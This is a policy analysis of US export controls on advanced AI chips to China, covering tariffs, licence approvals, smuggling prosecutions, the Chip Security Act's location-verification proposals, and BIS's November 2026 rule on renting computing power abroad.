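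The Constitution is the hardest obstacle, because Congress cannot amend it by passing a bill. Its Export Clause bars any "Tax or Duty" on goods that leave a state for export. The Supreme Court has applied the clause to charges closely tied to exporting, such as taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exported goods. It has allowed general taxes that happen to fall on exporters, such as a tax on a company's whole income. In the tariff's favour, customs officers collect it when the chip arrives, and it does not fall on every exported chip. But the chip arrives only to leave again, and the duty seems to apply because of where the chip is going. The government could charge exporters for a service, but the fee would have to reflect what the service costs, and a percentage of the chip's value does not. Fritz concludes that the arrangement has nearly the same economic effect as an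 export tax without its legal form.

US-made chips matter to all three disputes. The government's best evidence that it is not simply taxing exports is that a chip made in Arizona could go to China untaxed, but that is weak evidence while no such chip exists. If companies began making H200s in the United States for Chinese buyers, the government would have a stronger argument but collect less money. It could not easily extend the charge to those chips, because there would be no import to tax and the Constitution forbids taxing exports directly.

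The courts may never decide whether the arrangement is legal. Nvidia publicly welcomed it, and could lose its licences if it won a case against the tariff. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, citing the ban on licence fees, but they asked only to see company records.

### What Nvidia sold in 2026

BIS approved far more chips than Chinese companies received. Records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November show that exporters sought to send 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military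 companies, and together they account for 31% of the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. The approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, which excludes military users but defines them separately from the Pentagon's list.

If exporters had shipped all these chips, China would have gained at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, because an H200 has the same TPP as an H100 and an MI325X has more. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire 2026 output is also 880,000 H100-equivalents. The licences could therefore have roughly doubled the new AI computing power available to Chinese companies that year, a large concession for a policy meant to limit China's total compute.

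Exporters had shipped none of the approved chips by May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Beijing was by then a large part of the reason. In August it issued import licences case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Many of those chips were meant for Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong,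 and several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts Nvidia's sales of these chips to China in the previous quarter at $2.4 billion, about 2% of its revenue. That total covers the whole Hopper generation, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* points out, so H200 sales alone may have been lower. The total is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong, which would be worth $12 billion even at $20,000 each. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of them as sales to China in that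 quarter, or one of the figures is wrong. The 25% tariff on the $2.4 billion in sales would be at most about $600 million.

Kress gave no reason for the halt. Nvidia may have been responding to pressure in Washington, Beijing's import limits or both. The January rule remains in force, so the company could resume shipments.

### GAIN AI and AI Overwatch

Before the January rule, the Senate had tried to put American buyers first by statute. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren sponsored the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence). The Act would have required chipmakers applying for an export licence to submit a "Certification of Priority for United States Customers", as Baker Botts' *"America First" for AI Chips* explains. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) also called for BIS to refuse licences for the most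 powerful chips, including any with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It would have blocked exports of weaker AI chips to countries of concern while American buyers were still waiting for the same models.

The Senate passed the measure by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Congress left it out of the final bill, as Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) reported that December. Eastland describes a lobbying campaign against the measure that Nvidia led and the White House backed. When Huang told senators a year later that the best chips should go to American companies, Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill.

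*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a press release from Senator Jim Banks' office, says that the January rule incorporated GAIN AI's "core principles". That is fair for the priority given to American customers, but not for the most powerful chips, because GAIN AI would have had BIS refuse exports of the H200, whose TPP is more than three times 4,800.

The AI Overwatch Act would limit BIS's freedom to change its own policy. BIS eased the terms for the H200 without a vote in Congress, and it could do the same for Blackwell. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the bill and modelled its congressional review on the one for large arms sales. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as letting BIS license certain chips for China only if Congress passes a joint resolution of approval. The activist Laura Loomer objected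 that the bill would take control from Trump and give Congress a veto, which a later Democratic majority could use to let sales through or to obstruct the president. Mast called such criticism Nvidia's "lobbying talking points".

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks introduced in April, would instead sort chips into two classes. BIS would have to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip bound for China or a Chinese-owned company. That class includes any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 21,000, or at least 4,800 if it first went on the market after 1 January 2026. The date would prevent Nvidia from designing new chips just under the higher limit. The H200 would remain a "covered" chip, which BIS could license after giving two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice and certifying, among other things, that the sale would not reduce American supplies,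 including high-bandwidth memory. The bill would also cancel existing licences for China and suspend new ones until the administration had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

As introduced, the bill would loosen some controls for American cloud companies. A "trusted" US company could put its own chips in data centres abroad, except in D:5 countries, Hong Kong and Macau, without an individual licence, as long as it kept most of its computing power in the United States. The standards for trusted status would have to include a preference for chips from plants that support the revival of American chipmaking. This would be a rare case of licence terms depending on where chips are made.

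Lawmakers revised the bill before congressional leaders cleared it for the 2026 defence package. The White House added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues describe the ban on the most advanced chips as permanent, whereas Eastland reported in December that it would last at least 18 months. If it lasted only 18 months from enactment at the end of 2026, BIS could reconsider Blackwell sales to China from the middle of 2028.

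## Sales inside the United States, smuggling and location checks

Anyone may sell an AI chip to a company in Texas without an export licence, so a smuggler who could never get a licence to ship chips to Shanghai can buy them in the United States instead. He pays an American distributor, collects the chips and sends them abroad under a false description. Customs officers may catch the shipment at the port, but until then the export rules depend on what the American seller knows about the buyer.

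### When a domestic seller is liable

An exporter that ships a controlled chip without the required licence can face a civil fine even if it didn't know the rule applied. A distributor that delivers chips to a warehouse in Houston has not exported them, and it faces a more lenient standard. It breaks the regulations if it helps someone else export illegally, or if it sells, stores, finances or transports the chips knowing that an illegal export has happened or is about to happen.

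BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts, so deliberately not asking where the boards are going does not protect a seller.

BIS lets a seller take the customer's word unless there are warning signs. Its guidance lists several, such as a customer who refuses to say what the product is for, orders something that does not fit its business, offers cash for very expensive equipment, turns down routine installation, or gives a freight company's address as the final destination. Another sign, evasiveness about whether the goods will stay in the country, bears directly on domestic sales. A seller who notices any of these signs has to ask further questions, and if the answers do not settle the matter, it should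 drop the sale or take it to BIS.

Suppose a small trading firm in Texas orders 300 server boards, each carrying eight H100s, from a Texas distributor. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 2,400 chips alone would need about 1.7 megawatts, and the firm must have a data centre to put them in. The distributor can ask which one. If a data centre operator in Dallas confirms that it has leased the firm space and power, the distributor can deliver. If the firm names a storage unit near the airport, the distributor would take a serious legal risk by delivering, even though the sale is domestic.

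Criminal liability under the Export Control Reform Act requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, and the maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. A separate smuggling statute, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers people who buy or sell goods before export, knowing that someone intends to export them illegally. Agents can therefore make arrests while the chips are still in an American warehouse.

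The weak point is a long chain of sellers, each of which may have a plausible customer and clean paperwork, while only the last may know where the chips are really going. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He placed the diversion with "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips, which may be true and would also be a good legal defence.

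### Three cases that began in the United States

Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Court documents described by The Wire China show how one purchase worked. On 15 January 2025 a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 boards, which held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. The two sides agreed to split the order into three transactions, the first for 32 boards that Hao Global would collect from a distributor.

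A domestic sale like this needs no licence and is lawful unless the seller knows the chips will be exported. The price works out at about $23,000 a chip.

The investigation, called Operation Gatekeeper, also led to charges against two other businessmen. Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, identifies them as Benlin Yuan, the Canadian chief executive of an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a Chinese national who owned a technology company in New York. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI firm. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reported that the case became public in December 2025, when the government announced it had seized more than $50 million of GPUs bound for China and other restricted places.

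The second case is much larger and remains an allegation. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer, known as Supermicro, including co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the sealed indictment to 17 March and its release to 19 March. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* puts the value of the servers at $2.5 billion. The defendants allegedly shipped the US-assembled servers through Taiwan to another company, which had them repackaged for China. Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) describes the buyer as an unnamed Southeast Asian company. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

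The following week the Justice Department announced a third case, against two Americans and a Chinese national who had allegedly plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. These figures come from *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece. They work out to about $283,000 a chip, twelve times what Hsu agreed to pay, so the 600 items were probably servers with eight chips each.

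The same article describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove labels and attach new ones. If true, this suggests they expected an inspector to visit and count the servers.

Nvidia has a limited ability to check shipments itself. Huang told the senators that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of its chips, on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked. He said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is still investigating. The Commerce Department has since put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce*.

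### How many chips got through

Smugglers do not file export declarations, so any total for smuggled chips has to be inferred. The court cases give a lower bound. Dividing the value in each case by the prices above gives a rough number of chips.

| Case | Legal stage | Value | Implied number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | Guilty pleas, October 2025 | at least $160 million | about 7,000, at $23,000 a chip |
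| Supermicro-linked defendants | Charges, March 2026 | $2.5 billion | about 70,000, at $283,000 for an eight-chip server |
| The 600 "chips" | Charges, March 2026 | $170 million | 4,800, if they were eight-chip servers |

The total ranges from about 7,000 chips, counting only what defendants have admitted, to about 80,000 if prosecutors prove all their allegations. The low figure includes chips that Hsu failed to export. The high figure assumes one price for every server in the Supermicro case, but some servers may have contained newer, more expensive chips, which would mean fewer chips but more computing power.

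Another estimate comes from counting smuggling networks. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. That implies at least $800 million in sales, or about 35,000 chips at Hsu's price. Some of these deals may also appear in the court cases, so the two figures should not be added together.

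These numbers leave out undetected smuggling, which could be several times larger. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers have legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents since 2020. The admitted smuggling comes to less than 2% of that total and the alleged smuggling to around 17%, before any adjustment for newer chips. Smuggling would matter much for China's total compute only if it were at least as large as alleged.

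### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working since May 2025 on the Chip Security Act, a bill to detect the diversion of chips after they go abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June the act's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

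Under that text, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow people to reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country the department names. Covered chips are the data-centre processors in entry 3A090, the computers that contain them, and close equivalents. General-purpose processors and network switches are exempt.

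Four kinds of check would satisfy the requirement, and the department may demand different ones for different regions and companies:

- Inspectors visit the buyer's site periodically and audit or count the chips.
- An American company, its subsidiary or another body that the department trusts periodically attests that all the chips are accounted for. The American company must keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
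- The chip exchanges signals with a trusted "landmark" server, which checks its location.
- The department accepts some other method that shows with significant confidence that the chip has not been diverted.

The dummy servers show how the first of these could fail. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could hide violations before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits to prevent this. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point does not depend on it. Auditors would also be harder to fool if they checked serial numbers on running machines instead of counting boxes. The department could require both unannounced visits and serial number checks when it writes the rule.

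If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the June timetable would run as follows:

- Late July 2027: the department reports to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose.
- Late September 2027: it publishes draft regulations.
- End of December 2027: the final rule and the requirement itself are due.
- End of December 2028: the department completes its first assessment of stronger mechanisms, which it must repeat annually for three years.
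- End of December 2030: this is the last date for requiring any improvements that come out of the first assessment.

Officials could act sooner than these limits require. Rehman notes that the May 2025 version allowed 180 days for the basic requirement, half the present period. The text also became weaker between March and June 2026. Under the March version, which Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location or shows signs of tampering. In the June version, the rule "may include" that duty. The department can also waive the whole requirement if it finds, among other things, that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

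The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time-equivalent employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. That is small compared with one order the size of Hsu's, but the estimate excludes what exporters would spend.

The bill must not be read as directing the department to apply any requirement to chips in the United States, to require a kill switch or any feature that hinders the chip's functions, or to order physical changes to hardware. Senator Warren described the aim as tagging "any chip that leaves the United States", as Eastland reported.

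This limit affects the two largest cases differently. If the charges over the Supermicro servers are true, the defendants sold them to a foreign customer, and a location check on that customer's machines could have revealed that they were no longer there. Hao Global bought its chips in the United States, so under the Chip Security Act nobody would have recorded a permitted foreign address to check their location against. The bill would make such an export an additional violation, but Hsu was already committing a crime. The bill might help indirectly if Nvidia put the same location software on every chip it sold, which it would not have to do. A check could then show that a chip supposedly still in Texas was in Shenzhen.

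### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification through a landmark server relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A check could work in four steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the answer back.
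3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and notes how long the exchange took.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × *t* / 2 kilometres away. The distance is halved because the signal travels both ways. Suppose a company has a licence to run H200s in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a signed reply in 4 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 600 kilometres of Singapore, so it is not in mainland China. The nearest part of China's Hainan island is almost 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least about 13 milliseconds.

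Light travels more slowly in optical fibre, at roughly 200 kilometres a millisecond, so on an ordinary network the same reply would put the chip within 400 kilometres. Assuming 300 kilometres a millisecond is safer when someone may be cheating, because radio links can be faster than fibre.

Busy networks, indirect cables and the chip's processing time all add delay, so errors can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggler cannot make a distant chip seem nearer by passing its messages through a computer in Singapore, because the messages still have to travel to the chip and back. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may just be due to a congested line.

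Location checks based on reply times have limits. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in about a millisecond to rule out China. Placing servers closer to the data centre, or in several directions from it, would help. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could install it in a machine in Johor, which would answer correctly while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. Somebody could also disconnect the chip, so officials would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to investigate. The check also shows only where the chip is, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting the chip remotely.

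### Is the technology untested?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, objected to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing them into law could undermine trust in American chips abroad.

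Supporters answer that much of the technology already exists. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that working prototypes run on Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia has called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". It objects that the trade associations want proof at global scale before the law takes effect, when only a law is likely to bring about deployment at that scale. Independent experts told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was built into Nvidia's products.

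Nvidia seems to have been less cautious in private than its trade association. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the bill. He said in November 2026 that the company's representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But on 30 November the company announced that it would require neoclouds (firms that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits. This condition of sale makes it hard to keep arguing that location tracking is infeasible.

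The objection that location checks are untested has more merit. A prototype shows that the timing works when the owner cooperates, but not that the key is safe from an owner with a laboratory, months of time and physical possession of the chip, as any Chinese buyer of smuggled hardware would have. Congress could pay security researchers to attack the prototypes during the year before the rule is due. The objection applies mainly to signal checks, and the June text would let the Commerce Department accept an audit or attestation instead.

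The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law worries that a hacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might learn where sensitive government and military computers are, because American and allied customers would buy the same chips. The exemption for chips in the United States would not remove that risk if manufacturers built one version for everybody. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also warns that a badly calibrated mandate could erode foreign trust in American chips. Both concerns favour a simple mechanism that returns only a signature, and they make the audit option more attractive than it would be if stopping smugglers were the only goal.

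### The defence bill in December 2026

On 4 December Eastland reported that congressional leaders had cleared the Chip Security Act for the final defence package, together with the AI Overwatch Act on sales to China and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed very little and expected the text within days.

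None of the three was law on 5 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the package is a good way to get them passed. The White House has signalled support for some of the chip measures, Mint reports, but there are still signs of a confrontation with the president. European leaders have lobbied against the equipment controls. If the bills fail, lawmakers expect to bring back stricter controls in 2027, when Democrats will control Congress.

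### Whistleblowers and a register of American owners

A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would address the domestic side of smuggling. The bill, from Rounds and the Democratic senator Mark Warner, passed the Senate and went to the House. People who give BIS original information that leads to successful enforcement would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting site and 60 days to open an investigation after a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff who lawfully reported a violation.

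Smuggling needs warehouse workers, drivers, accountants and sales staff, and a reward gives each of them a reason to report it. A reward could have helped expose Hao Global's purchases, where a location check would have had nothing to compare. But rewards only help when an insider understands what is happening, and a distributor with a plausible buyer may have no one who does.

A register of domestic chip owners would not depend on anyone's good faith. The Chip Security Act allows the Commerce Department to record the location and user of each chip abroad, but does not require it to, and a sale between two companies in the United States would not be recorded. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, partly because it could be used under a future AI treaty. The department could also demand information from people who make or sell a chip that is being exported.

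To fill that gap, Congress would have to make sellers report large domestic sales, with the chips' serial numbers and the address where the buyer will install them, and make buyers report resales. Under such a rule, the records would have listed Hao Global as the owner of up to 2,400 chips, and an agent could have asked to see them. Giving a false address would have been an offence in itself, and easier to prove than what Hsu intended to do with the chips.

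The reporting threshold would be hard to choose. If Congress set it at 1,000 chips, a smuggler could avoid it by placing three orders of 800. Hsu's purchase was divided into three, for whatever reason. Banks face the same problem with cash, and Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold. A chip register would need a similar rule, or a threshold low enough to cover a single eight-chip server. A threshold that low would cover universities and hospitals as well as resellers.

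Foster told reporters in November that he would go further in the new year with a bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check on the licence before a chip could connect. Reuters described an earlier Foster proposal that would have stopped chips from starting up unless they were authorised under the export rules. If the new bill covered chips in the United States, it would also create a register of American owners, since somebody would have to hold each licence. It would give the government a power over domestic use that no export rule now provides, and a fault in the licensing system could shut down lawful American data centres.

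## Renting computing power across borders

A company can use AI chips without owning or receiving them. Suppose a developer in Shenzhen rents 1,000 H200s in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Its engineers log in from China, upload their program and training data, and download the finished model some weeks later. The Malaysian operator keeps the chips, and only data crosses the border. In November 2026, BIS dropped its control on the most valuable part of that data, the model's weights.

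In January 2009, in the passage WilmerHale quotes, BIS advised that providing computing power was outside the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It reaffirmed this advice in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS also considered that a company exported nothing when foreign customers used software on its American server, as long as they could not download the software or receive its code. This reading suits a statute about moving goods and know-how. But an official who refuses to let the Shenzhen developer buy 1,000 H200s is trying to keep computing power from it, and the developer can rent the same amount from Johor.

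After BIS tightened its rules on selling chips to Chinese companies, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review attributes this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, though it suspects that some of the chips went on to China. Import figures alone cannot distinguish chips used to rent computing power to Chinese customers from chips smuggled into China.

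### What the November rule requires

The remote access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over the rule.

The main provision, section 744.24, does not ban renting. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer (in-country) an AI chip, or a server containing one, if the supplier knows three things:

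- The chip is going to a data centre outside the United States.
- The data centre provides, or will provide, computing power to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.
- The computing power provided to those companies exceeds 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved.

Whoever ships or transfers the chips must apply for the licence, for example Nvidia, a Taiwanese server maker or a Malaysian operator selling its used machines. American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt. BIS reviews the applications case by case, so it treats a Chinese company that rents Blackwell chips in Osaka more leniently than one that tries to buy them, which faces a presumption of denial.

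An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in chips is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without triggering the requirement. Four racks of 72 B300s, a newer Nvidia chip, are enough to exceed the limit. At 700 watts each, 758 H100s would fill 95 servers and draw about half a megawatt. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

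For training a leading model, 758 H100s provide little compute. On 16-bit numbers, they can perform at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed, they would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes this as the level above which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

TPP measures speed, so the count ignores how long a customer rents. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under the threshold, although it can do over 300 times as much computing as a company that exceeds the threshold by renting 800 for a day. A Chinese developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, which would give it 7,000 chips without any operator exceeding the threshold. It could use these chips to run finished models or train several small ones. Training one large model across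 ten sites is much harder, because the chips must constantly exchange data.

The rule tries to stop a single operator from splitting its capacity by adding together "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. Lawyers differ on how to count customers. WilmerHale describes a total for all the restricted companies that a data center serves, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the amount provided to one such company. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, their total of 12.7 million TPP is over the limit on the first reading, but each company's 6.3 million is well under it on the second.

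### Customers, owners and later changes of use

A chip supplier usually knows who operates a data centre but not who rents the machines. Under the November rule, BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers and to be able to produce them. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS says this is meant to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. Huawei's former Honor business returned to its American suppliers this way.

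If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A German operator may have good commercial reasons for not telling Nvidia who its customers are, but it could lose its supply of chips if it refuses. Katten advises operators to write contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and give the operator the right to audit customers and cut them off.

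According to Holland & Knight, BIS's explanation of the rule also covers a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If a Singapore start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka to build a model on commission for a company in Beijing, the start-up's nationality does not exempt the arrangement. Read literally, the part about providing models could also cover a European developer that rents the same number of chips for its own purposes and sells access to its model to one customer in Beijing. That would restrict a lot of ordinary business, and BIS has not set a minimum share of the work that must be for the Chinese customer.

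The licence requirement still applies after the chips are installed. If a data centre in Osaka serves only Japanese customers for two years and then rents 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer (in-country), and the operator needs a licence for it. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. A supplier that ships without a licence must therefore warn the recipient that such a change needs BIS's permission.

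Data centres that were already providing computing power above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition an operator would break by continuing without a licence. In practice, the operator could find its next order of chips blocked by BIS.

An exception covers computing power that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products or content, like those used by online shops and social media companies. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the exception does not cover any system that generates new text, images or software. Katten found that BIS's explanation contradicts the rule, because under the explanation operators serving recommender systems can continue for only 90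 days before they need a licence. Katten advises companies to check with BIS before relying on the exception.

The boundary between recommending and generating content will be hard to enforce because the same H100s can switch between ranking videos and training a language model. Neither the supplier nor BIS can tell which the chips are doing without the operator's help.

### The dispute over chips "for an entity"

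BIS also says that some of this renting was already illegal. Since November 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence to ship AI chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In its explanation of the November 2026 rule, BIS says this control "is not, and has never been limited" to shipments that such a company receives. BIS also considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if the company buys them directly or indirectly, or if it is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre's capacity, meaning it uses more than 50%.

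The older control therefore depends on the customer's share of the data centre, while the new one depends on the amount of computing power. The table shows how both would apply to four data centres in Japan, all equipped with H100s, if a single Chinese company rented the chips and the supplier knew this when it shipped them.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s the Chinese company rents | TPP rented | Share | Licence under the new control? | Licence under the 2023 control, as BIS reads it? |
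|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.9 million | 60% | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 23.7 million | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | 5% | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 10% | Yes | No |

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. The lawyers' best evidence is BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014, which it had not withdrawn when it wrote the 2023 rule. The rule's text did not mention renting either. In the explanation published with it, BIS said it was concerned that China could use rented computing power to undermine the controls, and it asked for comments while it considered how to respond. That is hard to reconcile with its later claim that the rule already covered primary remote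 users. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS guidance issued in May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 control applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But the guidance does not settle whether the control covers a company that only rents chips, because a renter does not receive them.

BIS has a reasonable case for part of its reading. "For" is broader than "to", and if a Chinese company orders and pays for servers that a Malaysian firm then hosts, it is natural to say that the exporter shipped them for the Chinese company. The 50% test is weaker, because a tenant that uses 51% of a building may have had no part in buying the machines, and an exporter in 2024 could not have known that BIS would set the threshold there.

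The answer matters for sales made before November 2026, because an exporter can face a civil fine even if it did not know it needed a licence. BIS says companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". A supplier that discloses accepts BIS's reading and gives up its best defence. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing.

### Malaysia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates

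The November rule also requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who will use them. For example, a supplier needs a licence to send a single server of eight H200s to a Malaysian hospital group, even if the group has no connection with China. BIS reviews applications case by case and considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

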